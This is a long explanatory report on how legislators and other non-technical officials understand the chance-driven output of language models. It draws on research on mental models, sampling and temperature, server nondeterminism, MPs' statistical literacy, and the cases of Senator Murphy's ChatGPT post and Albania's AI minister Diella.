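# How Non-Technical Officials Form Mental Models of Stochastic AI Systems

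## Mental models, and how a language model produces an answer

A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Drivers, for example, have a mental model of their brakes. Legislators, regulators, prosecutors, judges and civil servants now need one for language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to the next piece of text and use them to generate text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Most officials who write rules for such products, investigate them or hear cases about them have no technical training in machine learning, and they act on whatever mental model they have.

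Language models are stochastic, meaning that chance partly determines their output, so the same system can answer the same question differently. Calculators and encyclopaedias don't behave this way, so a mental model based on them leaves out chance. Officials and legal texts have described a language model as a person with intentions, a database of stored records, a source with one settled opinion, and a device that either has an ability or lacks it. Leaving out chance can make a risk look larger than it is, when someone mistakes one strange answer for the system's constant behaviour. It can also make a risk look smaller, because a failure that occurs once in a thousand uses will probably not appear in a demonstration.

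### What psychologists mean by a mental model

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. According to *What are mental models?*, an online introduction to the theory, cognitive scientists continued to assume that people reason by the laws of logic until Philip Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) restates the theory with three assumptions. Each mental model represents what a set of possibilities has in common. Its structure matches, as far as possible, the structure of what it represents. It also represents what is true at the expense of what is false, which spares working memory but leads to predictable errors.

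The theory implies that an inference gets harder as the number of possibilities grows, and experiments support this. Johnson-Laird describes one in which members of the public had to combine two "either this or that" statements. Just over 20 per cent drew an accurate conclusion when the pair left two possibilities open, and fewer than 5 per cent did when it left five. Among Princeton students, the share fell from about 75 per cent to under 30. The most common conclusions fitted only one possibility, and Johnson-Laird comments that "we all prefer to think about just one possibility". These were logic puzzles, and it would be rash to base a theory of AI policy on them. Still, people with this preference are likely to think of a program that has many possible answers to a question as having only one.

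Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a second book called *Mental Models*, also published in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie contrast Johnson-Laird's general treatment with this book's chapters on particular subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects. Norman's chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguishes the device itself, the accurate account an engineer or teacher would give of it, and the picture in the user's head. Norman observed that this picture is incomplete and unstable, and that it has no firm boundaries, so people mix up similar devices. It need not be accurate, "but [it] must be functional".

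Norman's best illustration comes from watching people do sums on calculators. The participants were reasonably experienced, and they pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, whichever calculator they were using. The simple four-function calculator did take two presses to clear everything, but the other two types did not need clearing at all. The belief that they did was wrong, though it never produced a wrong sum. Users pressed an extra key or two and did not have to remember how each calculator worked.

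Wrong ideas about chatbots persist for much the same reason. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read acquaintance will ask clear questions, get usable replies, and see little that contradicts the idea. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine will often do well too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites research in which users confused generating text with searching for it. Lin calls such informal explanations "folk theories" and adds that researchers and policymakers hold them alongside technical knowledge. According to Lin, a folk theory is usually based on something true about the system, which people then mistake for the whole.

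Whether the error matters depends on the question. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, showed this with electric circuits. Some people think of current as water in pipes, with the battery as a raised reservoir. Others think of a crowd pushing through gates, where each gate is a resistor, a component that impedes the current. Both pictures give the right answer for a simple circuit, but they lead to different predictions when components sit side by side ("in parallel"). People with the water picture can easily see that two batteries in parallel drive no more current than one, because two reservoirs at the same height give no more pressure than one. But they tend to see two resistors in parallel as two obstacles and predict less current, when in fact more gets through than with one. The crowd picture makes this easier to see, since two gates admit more people.

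In the first experiment, seven students who consistently thought of water did better on the battery questions, and eight who consistently thought of crowds did better on the resistor questions. In the second, Gentner and Gentner taught the pictures to 18 beginners. On questions comparing the current through parallel resistors with that in a simple circuit, the crowd group got 93 per cent right, while two groups taught versions of the water picture got 58 and 70 per cent. The samples were tiny, and the first experiment's result was only just statistically significant. But the results followed the pattern Gentner and Gentner had predicted, which shows that people were drawing inferences from their pictures rather than just borrowing vocabulary.

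An official is like someone who has pictured electricity as flowing water for years and now has to answer a question about parallel resistors. An ordinary user wants one good answer, while an official wants to know what answers a product gives to everybody who asks, or how often it fails. A mental model that works well for using the product may not represent how often anything happens. Norman noted that people repair their models by using the device until they get a workable result, but an official can't do this by reading a single transcript attached to a complaint.

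### From scores to text

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives managers and other non-specialists a short, accurate account of text generation. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, any earlier conversation and hidden instructions from the product's maker, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means the token is a likely continuation. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token and adds it to the text. The calculation then starts again for the next token.

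The picking is where chance comes in. In sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, makes the draw more or less concentrated on the likeliest tokens. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/T), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In full:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

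Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5, each score doubles before the exponential is taken, so the values become 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities become about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the probabilities closer together.

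| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Two of the rows add up to 101 because of rounding. To draw a token at T = 1, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 selects the first token, one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third.

Hydari and Iqbal give an example with higher stakes, in which a customer-service program chooses among looking up an order, passing the case to a human, asking for clarification and denying the request. With the scores they assume, the probability of denial is 0.1 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 1.9 per cent at 1 and 7.9 per cent at 2. The model is identical in all three cases, and only the temperature, which is set in the software around it, changes.

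Small chances of drawing a less likely token also add up over the length of an answer. If the most likely token had a 99 per cent probability at each of 100 steps, it would be drawn at every step only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The model computes the scores for each new token from the text so far, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer. Many differences affect only the phrasing, but some change the substance.

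Lin emphasizes the resulting distinction between the distribution a model has learned and the particular sample on the screen. A screenshot proves that an answer was possible, but it is poor evidence of how probable the answer was and cannot show what other samples would have been.

The process still follows rules. The "random" numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal prove, one token at a time, that two copies of a model with the same text, settings and seed must produce the same answer if the underlying arithmetic also comes out the same.

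### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and takes the token with the highest score. With no random draw, the same question should get the same answer every time, but on commercial servers it often does not.

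Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions to produce a single token.

Rounding would not make results vary if the numbers were always added in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by Horace He and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order changes mainly because of batching, in which a server handles many customers' requests together to save time. Engineers had commonly blamed the many processors inside a graphics chip, which finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when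 the team ran the same large multiplication on such a chip 1,000 times, the results were identical. The number of requests in a batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, which changes the order of addition and slightly alters the final digits. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that is enough to change which one ranks first. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no user can see or control.

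To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. Most of the differences must have arisen later, because the 992 answers also diverged from one another. When the engineers forced the chip to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests were grouped together, all 1,000 answers were the same.

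The problem can therefore be fixed, but the fix slows the system down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with a first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that methods of this type cut the number of requests a server can handle by up to 74 per cent. Their own method, which keeps the size of the group constant by padding it with dummy entries, is considerably faster but guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the slowdown as the likely reason engineers still use repeatable generation mostly for debugging and verification and seldom for serving customers.

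Answers can also vary for reasons other than batching. Servers save time by storing results for text they have already processed, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing those results can alter an answer even when each request runs alone. The same paper cites research in which test scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Even specialists have believed that taking the top token every time makes a result reproducible, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) was still correcting that belief in November 2026.

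The Feynman test used one model and one open-ended request for a long answer, which gives small differences plenty of room to grow. *Eureka*, a Microsoft Research study (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), ran a dozen models three times each on identical questions at temperature zero. Three of the models were almost perfectly repeatable, but disagreement across the three runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 26 per cent on a sample of questions that combined text and images. These models are long out of date, but it is still relevant that the disagreements moved the scores for whole categories of question by only 1 to 4 per cent. A regulator comparing averages would hardly notice disagreements that might matter a good deal to a person who depended on one of the affected answers.

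At ordinary temperatures, deliberate sampling adds further variation, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts the probabilities from which the model samples. Repeatable answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Four reasons why two answers differ

Sampling and server effects together produce run-to-run variation, which means that the same system can give different answers to the same question. The same mechanism applies to questions of law. People often mistake run-to-run variation for differences that have other sources, or the reverse, and at least three of those sources need to be distinguished from it.

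Wording variation is a change in the model's answer when someone rephrases a question without changing its substance. The model computes its scores from the exact text, so different wording produces different scores and can change the answer, even at temperature zero on a perfectly repeatable machine. Asking the question many times in the same words does not reveal this variation.

Set-up variation comes from differences in the tools, instructions, time or number of attempts that a model gets. In one of Lin's examples, a program for answering genetics questions scored 0.83 with access to scientific databases, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The set-up of a chatbot that searches the web also changes slightly whenever the web does, even if the user types the same words.

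Answers can also change because a company has replaced the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Balachandran and colleagues compared successive versions within three model families and found that newer versions failed on some items that older ones had got right. In several cases this happened to more than 10 per cent of items, and it can happen even when the average score improves. An answer that an investigator recorded in March may therefore be impossible to obtain in June because the model has changed, rather than because of chance.

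People can tell the four causes apart by changing one thing at a time, but casual use changes several at once. Someone who asks a chatbot a question on Monday and asks it again in slightly different words on Thursday has changed the wording and taken another random draw, and the model version or search results may also have changed. If the answers disagree, the person cannot identify the cause from the disagreement alone.

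A model's weights, the numbers set in training from which it computes every score, stay fixed while people use it, so the natural explanation that the model learned something on Monday is nearly always wrong. Lin distinguishes three things that people confuse when they talk about a model's memory. The weights hold a compressed and imperfect residue of the training data. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far, and its length is limited. Outside the model, a product may keep logs, user profiles or documents and insert parts of them into later conversations, which looks much like remembering. An official who corrects a chatbot therefore changes the context of one conversation and possibly an entry in a user profile, but the next citizen to ask a question gets a model with the same weights. If the company later trains on its logs, it produces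 a new version of the model.

### What repetition does to a probability

Each answer is a single draw, so anyone judging a system has to think about many draws, and two short formulas cover most of what they need. Let p be the probability that a system succeeds on one try and k the number of tries, and suppose the tries are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances of another.

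probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

probability that every try succeeds = pᵏ

If a system completes a task 80 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, and the probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Which probability matters depends on the use. A criminal who wants working malicious code needs only one success and can discard the failures, provided there is some way to recognise the attempt that works, whereas a hospital needs every dosage to be correct.

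The first formula also applies to failures. A system's failure rate is the share of uses in which it produces a specified bad result. If that rate is one in a thousand, a tester who tries the system ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Over a thousand uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, and over ten thousand uses a failure is almost certain.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, and it can fail without changing the 80 per cent figure. The system might have an 80 per cent chance of success on every task of a given kind, or it might always succeed on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest. In the second case repetition doesn't help, and the probability of at least one success in five tries and the probability of five successes are both 0.8. The almost perfectly repeatable models in Balachandran and colleagues' study come close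 to this when run at temperature zero. Most systems lie between the two cases. For a mixture of easier and harder tasks that averages 80 per cent, the probability of at least one success in five tries is between 0.8 and 0.9997, and the probability of five successes is between 0.33 and 0.8. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can show where a particular system falls in those ranges.

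## What officials know about chance: the coin-toss test of British MPs

Pollsters have twice asked British members of parliament (MPs) how likely it is that two tosses of a coin will both come up heads. Each toss gives heads half the time, so the answer is half of a half, or 25 per cent. An official needs the same multiplication to judge how often an AI system will complete several tasks in a row correctly.

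### Two heads in two tosses

The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 97 MPs face to face between 1 November and 20 December 2011. The interviewers offered five percentages (15, 25, 40, 50 and 75), and MPs could also give another answer or say they did not know. Forty per cent chose the correct answer, 25. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, 45 per cent chose 50. The Society commissioned a second round from the pollster Savanta ComRes, which surveyed 101 MPs online between 17 November 2021 and 18 January 2022. This time 52 per cent were right and 32 per cent said 50.

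MPs may not have improved. In *Behind the numbers*, Masters calculates for the Society that, because only some MPs took part, the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from 30 to 51 per cent in the first round and from 41 to 61 per cent in the second. The change could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24. Masters thinks an improvement likely, and these figures support that. But the method also changed. "Spin a coin" became "toss a fair coin", and an online form replaced the interviewer, making it easier for MPs to look up the answer or ask an assistant.

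MPs did better than the public. A third company, Opinium, put the later set of questions to 2,001 UK adults in December 2021. Masters reports in a second *Behind the numbers* article that 25 per cent of them answered the coin question correctly, while 40 per cent chose 50 per cent. Guessing at random among the five listed percentages would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The breakdowns by party rest on a few dozen MPs each, and they changed considerably between rounds. In the first round, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*, 77 per cent of Labour MPs and 47 per cent of Conservatives gave a wrong answer. In the second round the parties were almost level. A more useful figure from the first round is that about 75 per cent of MPs felt confident when dealing with numbers. Since 60 per cent failed to give the right answer, at least 35 per cent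 of all MPs in that round must have felt confident and still failed.

The second round also included a harder question, closer to the ones officials face about AI. A test for a virus wrongly gives a positive result to one in every 1,000 people who do not have it. If you test positive, what is the probability that you have the virus? The correct choice was "not enough information to know", which 16 per cent of MPs and 15 per cent of the public picked.

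Suppose the test detects 80 per cent of infections, wrongly flags one in 1,000 uninfected people, and is given to a million people. If one person in 50 has the virus, the test finds 16,000 of the 20,000 infected people and wrongly flags 980 others, so a positive result is right 94 per cent of the time. If only one in 10,000 has it, the test finds 80 infected people and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so a positive result is right only 7 per cent of the time. The same problem arises when an education official hears that a program for spotting AI-written essays wrongly flags one honest student in 1,000. Without knowing how many students cheat and how many of those the program catches, the official cannot tell what share of the flagged students are innocent.

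MPs were better with averages. Given five rolls of a die, 64 per cent could work out the mean. This may help officials, who mostly receive information about AI systems as average scores, but an average does not show how much the results vary.

Masters concedes that a short set of questions measures statistical literacy poorly. The coin question is also limited as evidence of how officials understand AI, because it tests arithmetic and everybody who hears it already knows that a coin can land either way. People who ask a chatbot a question may not know that chance affects the answer.

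### How officials weigh uncertain evidence

Politicians are not noticeably better than other people at decisions involving risk. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave experimental decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone as non-politicians to common errors of choice. The politicians were more inclined to persist with something because they had already spent money on it, and more likely to keep whichever policy the task presented as the status quo. Their choices about risk also depended strongly on framing, meaning whether the same facts were described as a gain or a loss. Suppose a company tells a committee that its chatbot answers 97 per cent of medical questions correctly, and a critic says it gets three in every hundred wrong. The committee may well react differently to the two descriptions,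 although the failure rate is the same.

Civil servants often read the evidence on a politician's behalf, and a more detailed experiment examined how they do it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video. About a fifth were policymakers (programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff), and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Each participant considered a hypothetical programme, such as cash payments to families, and assigned probabilities to the effects it might have on school enrolment. Participants then saw the results of two invented studies and assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant expected, and whether they came with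 a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none.

The standard for comparison was Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It moves a person's estimate part of the way towards the new result, and the fraction depends on two variances, which measure how spread out the possibilities are:

weight on the new result = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the new result)

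Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study is precise, with a variance of 1, its weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official's estimate should move to 3.6. If the study is imprecise, with a variance of 16, its weight is 0.2 and the estimate should move only to 2.4.

Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. After seeing the new results, participants changed their estimates more for good news than for bad. They also paid too little attention to the margin of error, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. The evidence for variance neglect is less consistent, since only one of the three main tests of it was statistically significant. In a simulation using the estimated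 biases, a typical participant who had seen six studies was 95 per cent sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should have been 3.2 points wide.

Policymakers were not significantly more biased than researchers. The two groups may reason alike, or the study may have had too few policymakers to reveal a difference. Either way, it would be unfair to treat variance neglect as peculiar to government.

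The same mistake is easy to make with AI test results. A system that passes 19 of 20 trials and one that passes 950 of 1,000 both score 95 per cent. But with the usual statistical margin, the first system's true success rate could be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent, while the second's is between roughly 93 and 96 per cent. Someone who looks only at the score will treat the two results as equally good evidence.

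How information is presented makes some difference. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, none recruited as officials, Vivalt and Coville had participants bid tokens for study results of varying precision. For the most precise result, a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would have bid 39.8 tokens. Participants bid an average of 22.4 when they saw a 95 per cent confidence interval, the common way to state a margin of error. They bid 24.0 when they saw a 99 per cent interval, which contains the same information, and 25.9 when they saw the number of people studied. For the least precise result, the Bayesian would have bid 4.9, while participants bid 17.4 with the 95 per cent interval and 14.6 with the sample size. Seeing the sample size therefore brought bids closer to the Bayesian's, though participants still bid far too much for the least precise result. In a briefing, "We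 ran it 1,000 times" would probably work better than a confidence interval.

Training may also help. Vivalt and Coville cite earlier work in which teaching policymakers statistics, or giving them decision aids, had some success. The Royal Statistical Society has asked for something similar in Britain. Research Live's *Stats training vital for ministers, RSS tells political leaders* reports that the society wrote to the leaders of all the main parties after testimony to the COVID inquiry that Boris Johnson and others had been unable to interpret data properly during the pandemic.

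### Probability forecasts read as definite statements

A person can be good at calculating probabilities and still fail to notice that a statement is about probability. Weather researchers have studied this failure closely. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) call it the deterministic construal error, which means mistaking an expression of probability for a definite quantity.

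Researchers discovered by accident that some people mistake the uncertainty range in a temperature forecast for the day's high and low. Participants saw a predicted temperature with a bracket around it, and a prominent key explained that the temperature would fall inside the bracket with 80 per cent probability. Thirty-six per cent of them took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends, a bracket facing the other way and a key placed inside the forecast. They also replaced the bracket with a single temperature followed by a plus-or-minus sign, which forced anyone making the mistake to do a subtraction first, but people still made it. When the researchers removed the graphic and gave the same information in words and numbers, 94 per cent identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

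Joslyn and Savelli describe a German study in which most respondents thought that a 30 per cent chance of rain meant rain in 30 per cent of the area or for 30 per cent of the time. In another experiment, stating both possibilities, as in "70% chance of rain and 30% chance of no rain", reduced this misreading. People also made fewer errors with the bracket after they had used it once, but having the experimenter read the key aloud beforehand did not reduce errors.

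Professionals make the same error. In one study, a third of weather forecasters thought deeper red on a map meant more rain, when it meant a higher probability of rain. In another, most emergency managers and water-management experts misread a seasonal outlook in a similar way. Joslyn and Savelli suggest that a single definite outcome is easier to think about than several possible ones with probabilities attached. This fits Johnson-Laird's finding that people solving logic puzzles prefer to consider one possibility.

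The public does understand some kinds of uncertainty. People who receive a forecast of a single temperature do not expect it to be exactly right, and they correctly expect larger errors for days further ahead. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review by Joslyn and LeClerc, reports that putting numerical uncertainty into forecasts increased people's trust and gave them a better idea of what to expect, provided that the wording suited the decision they had to make. Verbal expressions work less well. Joslyn and Savelli cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99 per cent, while "possible" meant about 5 per cent to some and about 55 per cent to others. A company that tells a committee a certain failure is "possible" therefore gives it very little idea of how probable the failure is.

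These results may not apply directly to chatbots. The participants in the weather experiments misread a probability they were shown, whereas a chatbot normally gives one fluent answer and no probability. People have also seen many forecasts turn out wrong, but they seldom see the other answers a chatbot might have given. The definite reading is therefore probably more common with chatbots than with weather forecasts, though the experiments did not test this.

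### Where officials get their picture of AI

Officials can learn about AI by using a chatbot, or from demonstrations, witnesses, company representatives, their own staff and the press. How much each source contributes is unclear, but most of them tend to leave out chance. A demonstration consists of a few answers, usually to questions chosen by someone who wants it to go well. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from more junior staff. Those briefings can easily leave out margins of error. Lin cites studies which found that computer-science papers increasingly describe software in human terms, that news stories amplify this language, and that coverage focused more on danger and human-like AI after ChatGPT's release.

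Many officials say they know too little about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Fifty-two per cent said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI now, and 30 per cent said they would. Even so, on most of the questions about AI's effects, no more than about a quarter answered "don't know". Eighty-three per cent expected AI to increase surveillance, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two rounds.

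These figures are more than three years old, and many more officials have presumably used a chatbot since. They are also self-assessments, which can be a poor guide to knowledge. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), a study of 358 Taiwanese teachers, found a mismatch between how well people said they understood AI and how they did on a test of it. Joslyn and Savelli mention similar research on climate graphics, in which how well people thought they had understood a graphic was largely unrelated to whether they had. Some MPs, too, were confident with numbers but got the coin-toss question wrong.

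Hatz and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask officials where they feel least informed, for instance on the technical side. No published study appears to have directly tested whether officials understand that a chatbot draws its answers at random. The claim that many do not is inferred from what ordinary users believe and what institutions have written.

Testing it would not be difficult. The questionnaire for *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a survey of city residents, includes the statement that users sometimes get different answers from a generative AI "even though they asked the same question", and another that the phrasing of a request has no effect on the output. Researchers could put both statements to legislators. The weather research suggests a drawback, however, because a question that mentions varying answers reveals that answers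 vary. Joslyn and Savelli advise asking people what they think they are looking at before giving any such hint. Researchers could show officials a chatbot's answer and ask what the next person to type the same question would see.

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from the United States. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 adults and published the data, which Punya Mishra analysed in the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Respondents had to say what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question:

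| What the chatbot is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

Only the second answer in the table obviously allows for chance. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database will expect the same question to get the same answer, and may treat one odd reply as proof of what the database contains. Some of the 45 per cent may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, which do look things up, although the model still writes the reply.

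Regular users did no better than anyone else. Twenty-seven per cent of them chose the correct answer and 44 per cent chose the database. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that a chatbot can make things up (49 per cent against 52), although a gap that small could be chance. This counts against the idea that officials will form an accurate picture of the products by using them. It is what one would expect if a wrong idea rarely causes trouble in everyday use, as with Norman's calculator users.

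Officials have more formal education on average than American adults as a whole, and Mishra found that college graduates did better on a related question about how chatbots learn to write. British MPs also did better than the public on the coin question, but they did no better on the virus question, where the difficulty was noticing what was missing.

### Misconceptions in institutional policies

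The other indirect evidence comes from institutions' own documents. Lin sorts common errors about language models into six misconceptions and looks for them in the AI policies of three publishers of psychology research: SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA). Lin used the policies as they stood on 1 April 2026.

| Misconception | What is true | Policy language that Lin criticises |
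|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Basic training does consist of predicting the next token | APS: output can be linguistically "but not scientifically plausible" |
| Models give the average of the internet | Training produces a probability distribution over possible continuations | SAGE and APS: training that stops at a certain date can leave knowledge incomplete |
| Models just memorise their training data | They do sometimes repeat passages word for word | SAGE and APS: models may reproduce substantial text from existing sources |
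| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | Weights stay fixed, but a product may store information separately | APA: the organisation running the AI will probably have access to what people enter |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | It changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge | None |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without having a human-like mind | SAGE and APS: models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" |

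The misconception about averages has most to do with chance. People who hold it assume that a model must produce bland, typical text because it learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Lin replies that they are confusing the distribution with the samples drawn from it, and that whoever sets up the product chooses to make it bland. The policy language in that row of the table is a weak example because it concerns out-of-date knowledge. Lin complains that the publishers treat the training date as decisive, when a product that searches the web can find newer material.

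Several of the other quotations are also true but incomplete. Authors would be wise to assume that a company can see what they type into its chatbot, and the APA's sentence does not claim that the model remembers it. Lin objects that the sentence does not distinguish between weights, conversation and stored logs, which is a fair criticism of a technical document but a harsh one of advice to psychologists. Lin's objection to the claim about creative and critical thinking is stronger, because that claim treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks, without naming a task or giving a success rate.

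Publishers' policies set rules for authors but, unlike regulations, do not have the force of law. Lin chose the quotations to illustrate the taxonomy, so they cannot show how common such errors are. They do show that professional bodies with ready access to scientific advice can adopt this kind of wording. Lin also cites an analysis of guidance on generative AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. This guidance is closer to a government text, and it describes how models behave using metaphors that treat them as people.

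## Models described as persons: a US senator on ChatGPT and Albania's AI minister

In March 2023, US Senator Chris Murphy wrote that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry. In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama made a chatbot a government minister and promised that public contracts would become free of corruption. Both politicians described a program as a kind of person. Murphy made ChatGPT sound more dangerous than it was by suggesting that it had plans of its own. Rama's promise implied that the chatbot had no vices, which made it sound safer than it was.

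### ChatGPT and chemistry

Murphy posted his warning on Twitter about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry," he wrote. He added that nobody had programmed it to do so and that it "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked." He ended by saying that something was coming and that "we aren't ready."

In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had long admired Murphy, wrote that she thought he must have seen something that really disturbed him. Experts told Gizmodo that his claims were nonsense and might distract people from regulating data and making algorithms more transparent. Vice reported that almost every word was wrong.

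That is too harsh, because Murphy was right that nobody programmed the chemistry. Engineers don't write rules about acids into a language model. They collect an enormous amount of text, some of it about chemistry, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights. The procedure takes a passage, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually follows. It then calculates a penalty, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

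penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose the passage is "An acid and a base react to form a salt and", and the next word is "water". The penalty is 3.9 if the model gave "water" a probability of 2 per cent, and 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent. The procedure works out how to change each weight to reduce the penalty, changes them all very slightly, and moves on to more text. After a vast number of steps, the model tends to give high probabilities to correct statements about chemistry, because most statements in chemistry texts are correct.

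Engineers call this self-supervised learning, because the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label them. Murphy's phrase "taught itself" is close to that term, but "decided" was a mistake, because OpenAI chose the text and the procedure, and ChatGPT did not choose whether to study chemistry. It also wasn't learning chemistry from its conversations with the public, since its weights stayed fixed while people used it.

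OpenAI also made the knowledge available when it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Two months after Murphy's post, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the models more plainly in written testimony to the Senate, saying they work by "predicting the next likely word" and then each word after that. This description leaves out the random draw but does not suggest that the program has intentions.

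Twitter users attached a correction to Murphy's post, but the note contained an error too. According to Vice, it began with "ChatGPT is a system of averages," which is the misconception about averages on Lin's list. Neither the post nor the note would have led a reader to expect that two people asking the same chemistry question might get different answers, one of them wrong.

Murphy was wrong about the mechanism, but he may still have been right to worry. A company may not know in advance what a model will learn from its training text, and the ability to help with dangerous chemistry is a risk however the model acquired it. But the word "decided" makes the risk seem to come from the program's will, which a senator can do nothing about. The Senate could have asked OpenAI which chemistry tasks it had tested before release, how often the model completed them correctly, and how the model responded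 when people asked for help with poisons.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it. On 11 September Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", in which companies bid for government contracts, and that Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) quotes Rama calling it a "servant of public procurement".

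A week later, Rama interrupted his presentation to parliament to show a video of Diella. In it, a woman in traditional dress said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). She also told members that she was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

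Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and the president's decree approving the 16-member cabinet did not list Diella. The decree described the arrangement more accurately than the speech did, because it made a human being, Rama himself, responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

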